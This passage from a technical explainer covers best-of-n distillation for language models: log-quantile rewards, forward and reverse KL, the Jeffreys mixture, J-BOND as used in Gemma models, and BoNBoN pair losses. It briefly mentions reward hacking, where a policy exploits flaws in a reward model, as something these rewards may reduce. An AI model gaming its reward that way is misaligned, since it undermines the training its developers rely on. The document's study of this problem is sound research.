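The version with log u penalizes poor responses slightly too little, and the version with log F penalizes them too much. No reference response scores lower than A, so F(A) = 0 and L is minus infinity for any policy that ever returns A. A language model gives every possible response some probability, so on a prompt with a small set of possible answers, L is minus infinity for every policy and can't be used to compare them. The log u version is also a lower bound on J, because the bracket that corrects for repeated draws lies between 1 and n. It is therefore within log n of J, and it stays finite for every response the reference policy can produce. This makes log u the safer choice for short answers.

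### Only the ranking matters

Like π_BoN, the objective depends only on how responses rank, so any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves it unchanged. In ordinary reinforcement learning, doubling the scores has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β, so a β that works for one reward model may be wrong for another.

Using quantiles also removes the effect of differences in score spread between prompts. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, scored 100 reference responses to each of ten prompts with a reward model trained on human preferences about helpfulness. They found that the relationship between a response's score and its rank varied widely across prompts. With raw scores and a single β, the policy therefore moves further on prompts where the scores are more spread out. Balashankar and colleagues prove that with quantile rewards, in the continuous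 case, the optimal policy's win rate and its KL divergence from π_ref are the same for every prompt, whatever the reference policy and the reward model. For the log-quantile reward, both depend only on n. At n = 8, the win rate is 8/9 and the KL divergence is 1.20.

As with forward KL, a drawback is that the size of the reward margin has no effect. The policy's KL from the reference model is the same on a prompt where all the responses are about equally good as on one where the choice matters. Invariance also does not protect against a reward model that ranks responses wrongly.

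Sessa and colleagues conjecture that the log-quantile reward is more robust to reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward model. They attribute this to the invariance and to the shape of the logarithm. Balashankar and colleagues report less reward hacking after converting scores to quantiles. Their result supports the use of ranks but does not test the logarithm, because their method for improving single responses uses the quantile without a logarithm.

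### The shape of the logarithm

The logarithm is steep near zero and almost flat near one, so the reward changes much more among poor responses than among good ones. Multiplying log u by n−1 puts the reward on the same scale as KL(π‖π_ref). At n = 8, falling from the 50th to the 25th percentile lowers the reward by 7·log 2 = 4.85, while rising from the 90th to the 95th raises it by only 0.38. Each further halving of the quantile subtracts another 4.85, so the reward has no lower bound, but it can never exceed zero. Sessa and colleagues note that the reward encourages the policy to avoid bad responses more than to produce good ones.

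If the reward is the plain quantile u with the same multiplier of 7, falling from the 50th to the 25th percentile lowers the reward by 1.75, and rising from the 90th to the 95th raises it by 0.35. Near the top, the two rewards change by nearly the same amount, because log u is close to u − 1 when u is close to one. Near the bottom, they change by very different amounts. This is why Matrenok and colleagues can describe their policy, trained on the plain quantile, as an approximation to best-of-n with n = 1/β + 1.

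The plain quantile u is the best possible reward for winning single comparisons against the reference policy, because the average of u is exactly the win rate. At the KL of best-of-8, which is 1.20, the optimal policy for u wins 89.0% of comparisons, only slightly more than the 88.9% for log u. The two policies differ much more in how often they return a response from the bottom quarter. This happens about once in 1,000 responses with u and once in 65,536 with log u.

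Whether this protection is useful depends on how people use the model. Balashankar and colleagues calculated what happens when someone draws four responses and keeps the worst, as an attacker might when looking for a harmful answer. The log-quantile reward gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL than the plain quantile, but both were worse than a reward designed for that situation. When a user keeps the best of four responses, the most useful reward rises steeply at the highest quantiles, as exp(10u) does, because selection already removes most poor responses.

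In preliminary experiments, Matrenok and colleagues found that their method performed slightly worse with the logarithm of the quantile than with the quantile itself. They prove that when β is small enough, the choice between such functions does not affect the optimal policy, so they attribute differences in practice to the path training takes. Their method uses regression on existing responses, so the finding may not carry over to vBoN.

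The upper limit on the reward creates a problem late in training. A response that beats everything π_ref would produce has u = 1, and improving it further brings no additional reward. Matrenok and colleagues note that quantiles become less informative once a policy is far better than its reference. This happens sooner when reference samples are limited. With n = 100 and M = 200, a third of the responses from the best-of-n distribution would outscore every stored sample and receive the same reward. Matrenok and colleagues suggest replacing the reference policy with the improved policy from time to time and measuring quantiles against that.

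### Pass-or-fail rewards

The continuous formulas don't apply to pass-or-fail rewards because responses can tie. For these rewards, the formula for random tie-breaking from the first section gives the exact target.

Let p be the reference policy's pass rate on a prompt. For a failing response, F = 0 and u = 1−p, so best-of-n multiplies its probability by (1−p)^(n−1). For a passing response, F = 1−p and u = 1, so the multiplier is (1 − (1−p)^n)/p.

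The difference between the logarithms of the two multipliers is the reward gap between right and wrong answers, on the scale where the KL penalty has a coefficient of 1:

gap = log[(1 − (1−p)^n)/p] − (n−1)·log(1−p).

With p = 0.2 and n = 8, best-of-n multiplies the probability of each passing response by 4.16 and of each failing response by 0.21. The gap between the logs of these multipliers is 2.99. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure and β = 1/2.99 = 0.33 has the same target. So for pass-or-fail rewards, best-of-n distillation is ordinary reinforcement learning with a particular β for each prompt.

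That β varies considerably with the difficulty of the prompt, as the values for n = 8 show.

| Reference pass rate | Best-of-8 pass rate | Reward gap | Equivalent β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.9% | 2.15 | 0.46 |
| 20% | 83.2% | 2.99 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 99.6% | 5.54 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 99.999999% | 16.2 | 0.06 |

The gap is largest on prompts the model already answers well, because eight failures in a row are then extremely unlikely. On prompts it almost never solves, the gap approaches log 8 = 2.08. Dymetman shows that the pass rate a fixed β leads to depends on the model's starting pass rate. To reach 90%, a model that starts at 10% needs β = 0.23 and one that starts at 50% needs β = 0.45. He recommends choosing the desired pass rate and calculating β from it. Best-of-n does something similar, with a desired pass rate of 1 − (1−p)^n.

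Without the correction for ties, log u would give the wrong target here. A pass has u = 1 and a failure has u = 0.8, so at n = 8 their rewards would differ by only 1.56, and the optimal policy would pass 54% of the time instead of 83%. Balashankar and colleagues count a tie as half a win, which gives a pass 0.9 and a failure 0.4. Using the logs of these values increases the reward gap to 5.68 and the pass rate to 98.6%. With the strict F, a failure has a reward of minus infinity. To match best-of-n with pass-or-fail rewards, a developer therefore has to use the exact multipliers.

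### Why the divergence becomes infinite

The gap grows without bound as n rises. For a pass rate of 20%, it is 4.93 at n = 16 and 8.53 at n = 32, and each further draw adds about 0.22. In the limit, best-of-n never returns a failing response, and the target becomes the reference policy restricted to responses that pass, which Dymetman calls the filtered model.

Reverse KL can't be used with the filtered model as its target, because that model gives failing responses zero probability. For a failing response y, the term log π(y) − log π_BoN(y) contains the logarithm of zero, so the divergence is infinite if the policy ever generates one. Every language model policy sometimes does, because its softmax gives every token some probability. The divergence is therefore infinite both for a policy that fails once in a million responses and for one that fails half the time, so minimizing it can't favor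 the first.

At any finite n the target still gives failing responses a total probability of (1−p)^n, so the divergence is finite. Suppose a policy has the right proportions among passing responses and among failing ones, but fails 1% of the time on a prompt with p = 0.2. Its reverse KL is 0.09 at n = 64 and 2.2 at n = 1,000. The forward KL from the filtered model to the same policy is only 0.01, because it averages only over passing responses. In *MaD-RL* (2026), which trains language models to match chosen distributions, the reverse KL can also be infinite when a target contains zeros, so the reverse-KL experiments replace the zeros with a small positive probability, ε. In best-of-n with a finite n, (1−p)^n plays a similar role to ε, but it soon becomes extremely small as n grows.

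Dymetman proves that as β approaches zero, the target of ordinary reinforcement learning approaches the filtered model in forward KL, while its reverse KL to the filtered model remains infinite. A policy that could match the target exactly would therefore keep the full variety of passing responses. His toy experiment uses a policy that cannot. The responses are three-token sequences that pass if the first and last tokens match, but the policy chooses the last token based only on the second. The reference policy passes about 35% of the time. With a reward gap of 10, roughly that of best-of-22, the trained policy puts 97% of its probability on one of the nine passing sequences.

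## Where the two divergences disagree, and the Jeffreys mixture

Forward and reverse KL are both zero at π_BoN and positive everywhere else, so if the policy can represent π_BoN, they have the same minimizer.

When each response has its own adjustable score, as in the earlier softmax examples, neither loss has a false minimum where training can get stuck. The gradient of the forward KL with respect to y's score is π(y) − π_BoN(y), which is zero for every response only when the policy matches the target. For the reverse KL, the gradient is π(y) times the difference between log(π(y)/π_BoN(y)) and its average under the policy. This is zero for every response only if π/π_BoN is the same for all responses, and since both distributions sum to one, that ratio must be 1.

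With a fully flexible policy, exact gradients and unlimited training time, the choice of loss would therefore affect only how much computation training needs. In practice, the policy may be unable to represent the target, training stops early, and the developer has to estimate the gradients from samples. The first problem affects even very large models, because they use the same parameters for every prompt. A large network can fit almost any distribution for a single prompt, but an update that improves one answer also changes many others.

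### A policy that can only choose between two styles

The four-response example shows how the two losses can disagree when the policy is limited. As before, n = 4 and the target gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.004, 0.059, 0.254 and 0.684. Suppose the policy can only choose between two styles. Style 1 produces the worst response, A, or the best, D, and style 2 produces one of the middle responses, B or C, each with equal probability within its style. Style 1 might be long, ambitious answers that are either excellent or badly wrong, and style 2 might be short, cautious ones.

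Training can change only one number, the probability of style 1. The reference policy uses each style half the time.

| Loss minimized | Probability of style 1 | Probability of A | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.688 | 0.344 | 0.518 | 1.380 | 1.314 |
| Reverse KL | 0.298 | 0.149 | 0.841 | 1.058 | 1.302 |
| Equal mixture of the two | 0.486 | 0.243 | 0.601 | 1.136 | 1.386 |

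From the same starting point, forward KL trains the policy to use style 1 more often than the reference policy does, while reverse KL trains it to use style 1 less often.

This happens because reverse KL averages the logarithms of the target probabilities, while forward KL depends on the probabilities themselves. The average reward quantile can't explain it, because it is 0.625 for both styles. That equality is also why all three policies in the table win exactly half of their comparisons with the reference policy, counting a tie as half a win.

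| | Style 1 (A or D) | Style 2 (B or C) |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward quantile | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Average target probability | 0.344 | 0.156 |
| Average log of target probability | −2.96 | −2.10 |

The forward KL is lowest when the policy uses each style as often as best-of-4 does. Best-of-4 returns A or D 68.8% of the time, and nearly all of those responses are D. The policy that minimizes the forward KL also returns A or D 68.8% of the time, but it must return the two equally often. It therefore returns A, the worst response, 34% of the time, more often than the untrained model does.

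The reverse KL is lowest when the odds of style 1 over style 2 are exp(−0.86) = 0.42, where −0.86 is the difference between their average logs. Because log 0.004 is −5.5, the possibility of returning A outweighs that of returning D. If the reward were the quantile u instead of its logarithm, both styles would receive the same reward, and the KL penalty would keep the policy at one half.

In this example, the reverse-KL policy produces bad outputs less than half as often as the forward-KL policy, and its entropy is only 0.012 lower. Its entropy also stays far above log 2 = 0.69, the minimum possible here because each style contains two responses. The usual labels, mode-covering for forward KL and mode-seeking for reverse KL, describe this result poorly, since they suggest that a policy trained with reverse KL should settle on a few responses and lose variety.

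In Dymetman's three-token experiment, described in the previous section, the policy instead put 97% of its probability on one sequence. It could not spread its probability over several passing sequences without also producing failing ones. In both cases, training with reverse KL makes the policy less likely to produce outputs that are improbable under the target. How much variety the policy loses depends on what else it would have to produce to keep that variety.

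Which policy is better depends on how it is used. Someone who reads a single answer gets the worst response 15% of the time from the reverse-KL policy and 34% of the time from the forward-KL policy. If the system draws four responses and keeps the best, the forward-KL policy yields D 81% of the time and the reverse-KL policy 48%.

Training on either divergence alone gives a policy 0.32 above the other's minimum, while training on the equal mixture gives one about 0.08 above both minimums. However, the mixture's policy uses style 1 with probability 0.486, almost the same as before training, because the two gradients point in opposite directions here and largely cancel.

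### Training that stops early

Even when the policy can represent the target exactly, the two losses change the policy differently as it approaches the target. We can see this by taking one gradient step of size 1 from the reference policy in the version of the example with a separate score for each response.

| Response | Before training | After a forward KL step | After a reverse KL step | After an equal-mixture step |
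|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (worst) | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.106 | 0.142 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.199 | 0.208 | 0.205 |
| C | 0.250 | 0.242 | 0.301 | 0.272 |
| D (best) | 0.250 | 0.371 | 0.385 | 0.381 |

The best response gains about the same amount under both losses, but the reverse KL step removes more than twice as much probability from the worst response and gives most of the extra to C. If training stopped here, the two policies would differ mainly in how often they produce A, but with enough further steps both would converge to the same distribution.

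### Estimation error

Best-of-n winners are exact samples from π_BoN, so the forward KL gradient is correct on average, though noisy. The reverse KL gradient also depends on how accurately the developer estimates each reward quantile.

Sessa and colleagues point out that errors in the quantile u matter more as n grows, because π_BoN depends on u^(n−1). In their summarization experiments, they drew 16 reference samples per prompt and estimated u as the share of those samples that scored no higher than the response. For a response of median quality, this estimate has a standard deviation of 0.125, so log u is typically off by about 0.25. The gradient multiplies that error by n−1, which makes it 0.75 at n = 4 and 3.75 at n = 16.

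Poor responses cause a more serious problem. A response at the tenth percentile scores below all 16 reference samples about 19% of the time, which makes its log-quantile reward minus infinity. The BOND paper describes the reward used in these experiments as the estimated quantile in one place and as its logarithm in another. Using the quantile itself would avoid the infinity but change the target, as the previous section explained.

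Sessa and colleagues also tried replacing the count with a learned estimate. They fine-tuned a copy of the reference model as a classifier that takes a prompt and a response and predicts whether a fresh reference response would score no higher. The predicted probability estimates u. Because the classifier can generalize across similar prompts, it needed only one reference sample per prompt at each step. At n = 8, the policy trained this way had KL divergences and log quantiles very close to those obtained by counting.

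### The Jeffreys mixture

The Jeffreys mixture is a weighted average of the two divergences:

J_w(π) = (1−w)·KL(π_BoN‖π) + w·KL(π‖π_BoN),

where w is between 0 and 1. Setting w = 0 gives forward KL and w = 1 gives reverse KL. The name comes from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, whose 1946 paper on prior probabilities is the source for the symmetric version, in which both directions count equally. Sessa and colleagues call their weighted version a generalized Jeffreys divergence and write β for the weight. Both parts are zero at π_BoN, so the mixture has the same minimizer as they do.

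Sessa and colleagues introduced the mixture because they expected that forward KL could leave the policy spread too widely and that reverse KL could make its entropy collapse. Two mistakes in the four-response example show what each divergence detects. In both, the policy's other probabilities stay in the correct proportions to one another.

| Mistake | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
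| The policy returns C one time in a million instead of 25% of the time | 2.94 | 0.29 | 1.62 |
| The policy returns A 10% of the time instead of 0.4% | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The forward KL is ten times as large as the reverse KL when the policy drops a good response, and less than half as large when it produces too many bad ones. The Jeffreys mixture penalizes both mistakes, but each less strongly than whichever KL penalizes it more.

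A low value of the mixture also limits both divergences. If J_w is at most ε, then the forward KL is at most ε/(1−w) and the reverse KL is at most ε/w, because neither term can be negative. With equal weights and a mixture value of 0.05, neither divergence can exceed 0.10. A low value of one divergence alone does not limit the other. For example, the earlier policy that occasionally produces something π_ref never would has a tiny forward KL but an infinite reverse KL.

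The gradient is the weighted sum of the two gradients from the earlier sections:

∇J_w(π) = −(1−w)·E_{y∼π_BoN}[∇log π(y)] − w·(n−1)·E_{y∼π}[∇log π(y)·(R(y) − b)].

The first term is supervised training on best-of-n winners. The second is a policy gradient on the policy's own responses, where R(y) is again the log-quantile reward minus the KL penalty and b is the baseline. A training step therefore needs responses from both the reference policy and the policy being trained. The developer can train on the best of the reference responses for the first term, and use all of them to estimate the quantiles of the policy's responses for the second.

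### Equal weights do not mean equal influence

At the start of training, the reverse KL is always larger than the forward KL, and the gap grows with n, so a weight of w = 0.5 does not make them contribute equally. The table below shows their ratio, calculated from the starting distances in the first section. It also shows the weight that would make the two parts of the mixture equal at the start, and how much longer the reverse KL gradient is than the forward KL gradient.

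| n | Reverse KL divided by forward KL | Weight w that equalizes the two parts | Length of reverse gradient divided by forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.39 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.28 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 4.1 | 0.20 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 6.7 | 0.13 | 5.6 |

The last column is a better guide to training because the gradients determine how the policy moves. It assumes a softmax policy with many equally likely responses. The forward KL gradient changes the score of a response at quantile u in proportion to n·u^(n−1) − 1, and the reverse KL gradient changes it in proportion to (n−1)·(log u + 1). The root-mean-square sizes of these expressions are (n−1)/√(2n−1) and n−1, so the reverse KL gradient is √(2n−1) times as large by this measure.

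The imbalance shrinks as training proceeds. When the policy is close to π_BoN, the two divergences are nearly equal for any n. If the policy can get that close, a fixed weight of 0.5 gives mostly reverse KL training at first and a more even mixture later.

A policy that can't match the target never reaches the even stage. The next table shows the probability of style 1 that minimizes each loss in the two-style example, for several values of n.

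| n | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.406 | 0.453 |
| 4 | 0.688 | 0.298 | 0.486 |
| 8 | 0.900 | 0.161 | 0.493 |
| 16 | 0.990 | 0.037 | 0.365 |

As n grows, the forward KL policy uses style 1 almost all the time, while the reverse KL policy almost never does. The mixture policy uses style 1 about half the time up to n = 8. By n = 16 it has moved clearly towards the reverse KL policy, because the target probability of A is about one in four billion and its logarithm outweighs the other terms in the objective.

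The factor n−1 in the gradient can also lead a developer to change the weight w by accident. The previous section divided the reverse KL objective by n−1 to put it in the usual form for reinforcement learning. If a developer takes that form from existing code and adds it to a supervised loss with equal weights, the effective w is 1/n instead of 0.5. At n = 16 that is about 0.06, so the supervised term has far more influence than intended. At n = 2 the factor is 1, so w is still 0.5.

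### One J-BOND update

J-BOND, the practical version of the method, always uses n = 2, which keeps the imbalance between the two parts small and means each winner requires only two samples. It replaces the fixed reference policy with an anchor, a second copy of the model that changes during training. Sessa and colleagues used w = 0.5 and batches of 128 in their main J-BOND experiments.

For each prompt in the batch, an update works as follows.

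1. The policy generates one response, y, and the anchor generates two. The reward model scores all three.
2. The supervised term raises the log-probability of the better anchor response, which is an exact sample from the anchor's best-of-2 distribution.
3. The response y receives a reward of −log 16, or about −2.77, if it scores lower than both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise.
4. Subtracting log π(y) − log π_anchor(y) from this reward gives the return. The KL penalty coefficient is 1/(n−1) = 1, so this term needs no further scaling.
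5. The policy gradient term raises or lowers the log-probability of y according to whether its return is above or below the baseline, such as the average return of the other responses in the batch.

Suppose the anchor responses score 3.1 and 1.4 and the policy's response scores 0.9. The policy's response is worse than both, so its reward is −2.77. If the policy is also 1.2 times as likely as the anchor to produce it, the return is −2.77 − 0.18 = −2.95. With a baseline of −0.9, the update makes this response less likely, with a weight of 2.05, and also trains the policy to imitate the response that scored 3.1. If the policy's response had scored 2.0, its reward would have been 0 and the update would have made it more likely.

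The anchor starts as a copy of π_ref, and after every update its weights move a small fraction of the way towards the policy's weights (2% in the main Gemma 7B experiments). The policy learns to match the best of two draws from the improving anchor, so the equivalent n relative to π_ref keeps growing, and the developer does not have to choose it in advance.

J-BOND can include an extra penalty, γ·KL(π‖π_anchor), to keep the policy closer to the anchor. This penalty has the same form as the one already inside the reverse KL, so the two add up. With w = 0.5 and γ = 1, the KL penalty coefficient in the reverse KL part rises from 1 to 3. By the conversion n = 1/β + 1, the target of that part changes from best-of-2 to best-of-1.33. The pseudocode in the BOND paper gives the extra penalty the wrong sign, which would push the policy away from the anchor. The objective in the main text has the correct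 sign.

### Why the reward is −log 16

With two anchor responses, the estimated quantile can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and its logarithm is minus infinity whenever the policy's response is worse than both anchors. Sessa and colleagues therefore replaced the logarithm with a simpler reward that is close to log u on average.

A response at quantile u is worse than one anchor response with probability 1−u, and worse than both with probability (1−u)². Its expected reward is therefore

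−log 16·(1−u)².

Sessa and colleagues chose the constant so that this would equal log u for a response of median quality (u = 0.5). Such a response is worse than both anchor responses a quarter of the time, and a quarter of log 16 is log 2.

| Reward quantile u | Expected J-BOND reward | log u |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.25 | −2.30 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.9 | −0.03 | −0.11 |

The expected reward is close to log u at the tenth percentile and the median. At the ninetieth percentile, it is only about a quarter of log u, but both are close to zero. The approximation fails at the very bottom because the expected reward cannot go below −2.77. At the first percentile, the expected reward is −2.72, while log u is −4.61.

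Comparing the policies these rewards lead to is a clearer test. Reward noise averages out of the policy gradient, so the expected reward determines the target of the reverse KL part. That target multiplies the anchor's probability of a response by a factor proportional to 16^(−(1−u)²), while best-of-2 multiplies it by 2u.

| Reward quantile u | Factor with the J-BOND reward | Factor for best-of-2 |
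|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.86 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 1.91 | 2.00 |

The two targets are very similar. A policy that reached the J-BOND target would beat a single anchor response 67.6% of the time, compared with 66.7% for best-of-2. They differ mainly on the very worst responses, which keep about 12% of their original probability under the J-BOND target and almost none under best-of-2. This weakens the protection against bad outputs that distinguishes log u from the plain quantile. The supervised term partly compensates because its target is the exact best-of-2 distribution.

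The reward is noisy. For a median response, it is −2.77 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is 1.20 around an average of −0.69. Sessa and colleagues call the estimate crude but accept the noise because generating text is the slowest part of training. They also tried giving a separate reward to responses between the two anchor responses, but saw no gain.

The approximation works only if ties are rare. Suppose the reward is pass-or-fail and the anchor's pass rate is p. A failing response scores lower than both anchor responses only if both pass, which happens with probability p², and a passing response never receives the penalty. The expected reward gap between a pass and a failure is therefore p²·log 16, whereas matching best-of-2 with random tie-breaking requires a gap of log[(2−p)/(1−p)].

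| Anchor's pass rate | Gap with the J-BOND reward | Gap required for best-of-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.001 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.25 | 2.40 |

On difficult problems, the reverse KL part provides almost no signal, so the policy must learn mainly from the supervised term. How the condition handles ties also matters a great deal. In one place, the appendix to the BOND paper applies the penalty when the response scores lower than or equal to both anchor responses, instead of only when it scores strictly lower than both. At a pass rate of 20%, this would raise the gap from 0.11 to 2.66, more than three times what best-of-2 requires.

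### Use in Gemma models

Google DeepMind has used this method in its Gemma models, a family of language models with publicly available weights that it introduced in *Gemma* (2024). In the 2024 preprint of the BOND paper, Sessa and colleagues state that J-BOND was the algorithm used to fine-tune several of them:

- Gemma 1.1, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters
- RecurrentGemma, a more efficient variant with a different architecture, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters
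- CodeGemma 1.1, a version for programming

The version of the paper published in 2025 omits this list.

The evidence for later models is less direct. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports using a reinforcement learning algorithm similar to the one for Gemma 1.1, with a new reward model about ten times the size of the policy. It does not name BOND, but together with the preprint it implies that the algorithm was J-BOND or something close to it.

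The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) does name BOND. Gemma 3's developers first trained each model to imitate a larger one, then applied reinforcement learning based on "improved versions" of BOND and two related methods, WARM and WARP. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, and WARP averages the weights of several policies. The rewards came from human preferences, running code and checking answers to mathematics problems. The last two kinds of reward are often pass-or-fail, and the original J-BOND reward works poorly in such cases. The report's account of the training does not describe the improvements or give a value for w.

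Gemma 3's 27-billion-parameter model scored 1338 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on blind comparisons by people, against 1220 for the Gemma 2 model of the same size. The gain can't be credited to the Jeffreys mixture, because the developers changed the architecture, training data and rewards at the same time.

It is uncertain whether Google DeepMind still uses BOND. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes post-training similar to Gemma 3's, plus a mode in which the model reasons before answering, but does not mention BOND. Another model in the family, *T5Gemma 2* (2025), which uses separate networks to read the input and write the output, was trained without reinforcement learning. It learned only to imitate a stronger model, using much less computation than Gemma 3.

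## Losses on pairs: training on the best and the worst response

Supervised training on best-of-n winners discards n−1 of every n responses. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) proposes BoNBoN, a method that also trains on the worst response. For each prompt, the developer draws n responses from the reference model and trains the policy on the highest-scoring one, y⁺, and the lowest-scoring one, y⁻.

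The loss has two terms. One is the usual supervised loss on y⁺. The other depends on the gap

h = log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)),

which measures how far training has pushed the two log-probabilities apart. It is zero when π = π_ref. The second term is (h − g)², where g is a target gap that depends only on n.

This squared loss comes from IPO, an earlier method for fine-tuning on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In IPO the target is 1/(2β), and the developer has to choose β, which acts as the KL penalty coefficient. BoNBoN calculates the target from n instead.

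### The target gap

In the continuous case, best-of-n multiplies the reference probability of a response by n·u^(n−1). A policy equal to π_BoN therefore has the gap

h = (n−1)·(log u⁺ − log u⁻),

where u⁺ and u⁻ are the reward quantiles of the best and the worst response. The target g is the average of this expression, so it requires the average of log u for the largest and the smallest of n draws.

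Reference quantiles are uniform between 0 and 1, so −log u has an exponential distribution with mean 1. This is the distribution of the waiting time for an event that happens at a constant rate of one per unit of time. Picture n such events, all pending at once. The best response corresponds to the shortest wait, which averages 1/n because any of the n events can end it. After that, n−1 events are pending, and the next one takes 1/(n−1) on average, and so on until the last one takes 1. The longest wait, which corresponds to the worst response, therefore averages 1/n + 1/(n−1) + … + 1/2 + 1. Subtracting the shortest wait removes the 1/n, which leaves

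g = (n−1)·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)).

Gui and colleagues reach the same result by integration. At n = 8 the expression gives 7 × 2.593 = 18.15, which matches the β = 0.02755 used in their experiments, since 1/(2 × 0.02755) = 18.15. Amini and colleagues, who use BoNBoN as a baseline in the vBoN paper, print the reciprocal of this expression. The reciprocal would be 0.055 at n = 8, and a policy trained towards that value would hardly move from π_ref.

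| n | Target gap | Part from raising the best response | Part from lowering the worst response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 5.50 | 0.64 | 4.86 |
| 8 | 18.15 | 1.20 | 16.95 |
| 16 | 49.77 | 1.84 | 47.94 |

Nearly all of the gap comes from the worst response. The part from the best response equals the forward KL at the start of training.

### Matching the gap without matching the distribution

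Gui and colleagues state that π_BoN minimizes the squared loss when data are unlimited. Their theorem shows only that π_BoN has the right gap on average, which is a much weaker property.

Under π_BoN, the gap varies widely between pairs. With n = 8 and a best response at the 95th percentile, the gap is 27.0 if the worst response is at the 2nd percentile and 10.9 if it is at the 20th. The gap's standard deviation across prompts is 8.6. The squared loss penalizes both pairs because their gaps differ from 18.15, so it pushes a policy that already equals π_BoN away from π_BoN.

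The next table compares several policies at n = 8 in the continuous case, where both responses in a pair come from the same eight draws.

| Policy | Average gap | Squared loss | Win rate against π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 0 | 329 | 50% |
| π_BoN | 18.15 | 74 | 88.9% |
| π_ref reweighted by exp(23.3·u) | 18.15 | 9.4 | 95.7% |
| Two levels: upper half e^18.15 times as likely as lower half | 18.01 | 2.6 | 75.0% |
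| Policy with the lowest squared loss | 18.04 | 1.9 | 81.4% |

The third policy has exactly the right average gap but is much further from the reference, with a KL divergence of 2.15 instead of 1.20. The two-level policy does not distinguish between responses within the same half. It still has a far lower loss than π_BoN, because its gap is exactly 18.15 on the 254 out of 256 prompts where the best response comes from the upper half and the worst from the lower half.

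The policy with the lowest loss is a smoothed version of the two-level one. These are the factors by which it and best-of-8 multiply reference probabilities:

| Reward quantile u | Best-of-8 | Lowest squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.0003 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 1.07 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

Training on best-versus-worst pairs almost eliminates responses from the lower half but barely distinguishes good responses from excellent ones, because the pairs contain little information about that distinction. With n = 8, both responses come from the upper half for only one prompt in 256, on average. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes a similar trade-off for reward models, where a larger n makes each comparison clearer but leaves comparisons between intermediate responses underrepresented.

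The mismatch is easiest to verify at n = 2, where the target gap is 1. The gap under π_BoN has mean 1 and variance 1, so π_BoN has a squared loss of 1. The untrained policy has a gap of zero, which gives the same loss. The minimizer is π_ref reweighted by exp(2u), with a loss of 1/3. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces this kind of policy when the reward is the plain quantile.

A developer could fix the loss by giving each pair its own target, (n−1)·(log u⁺ − log u⁻). Then π_BoN would have a loss of zero. But this requires estimating both quantiles, and the estimate for the worst response would be especially noisy.

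### The logistic loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known method for training on pairs, uses a logistic loss instead of a squared one:

−log σ(β·h), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The loss falls as h rises, and it never penalizes a gap for being too large. Pukdee and colleagues analyze this loss for reward models. Their results carry over to DPO, which replaces the reward with β·log(π/π_ref). When both responses come from the same n draws and there are no ties, the better one is always preferred. Widening the gap then always lowers the loss, so the loss has no finite minimizer without some limit on the model.

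A loss on pairs can have the best-of-n distribution as its minimizer, but the developer has to pair the best-of-n winner with a fresh, independent draw from π_ref instead of the worst response. A few pairs then have the worse response marked as preferred, which stops the gap from growing forever. Pukdee and colleagues show that the optimal reward is then log(π_BoN/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. For DPO with β = 1, the optimal policy is therefore π_BoN itself, even when there are only a few possible responses.

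### What the supervised term adds

The squared loss depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities, so it does not change when both fall by the same amount. A policy could lower the log-probability of the best response by 5 (making it 148 times less likely) and that of the worst by 23.15, and still have a gap of exactly 18.15. The lost probability has to go to other responses, and Gui and colleagues found that it tended to go to very long ones.

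BoNBoN prevents this by adding the supervised loss:

α·(−log π(y⁺)) + (1−α)·(h − g)².

The supervised term increases when the best response becomes less likely. Even a small weight on this term can be enough to counter such a drop, because the squared loss does not change when both log-probabilities shift by the same amount.

Gui and colleagues set α = 0.005 so that the two terms would contribute about equally, but with the loss as written, they cannot do so at the start of training. The squared loss begins at 18.15² ≈ 329, while a 100-token response with an average loss of 1.5 per token contributes 0.005 × 150 = 0.75. Unless the code rescales the log-probabilities, the terms become comparable only when the squared loss has fallen to about 1. The supervised term's weight is also too small to do much to correct the squared loss's target. In the continuous case, the combined loss has almost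 the same minimizer as the squared loss alone.

### BoNBoN's experiments

Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN with n = 8 on single-turn dialogue, using 106,754 examples from Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and on summarizing Reddit posts, using 92,831 examples from OpenAI's TL;DR dataset. For both tasks, the reference policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, after supervised fine-tuning on the responses people preferred.

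The experiments used a publicly available reward model as the ground truth to pick the best and worst of the eight responses, relabel the original human preferences for the baselines, and compute the final win rates against the reference policy. The results therefore show how well each method optimizes a given reward, but not whether people would prefer the outputs.

The baselines were:

- supervised training on the best of eight responses alone
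- IPO and DPO on the original preference pairs
- IPO and DPO on the same best and worst responses that BoNBoN used

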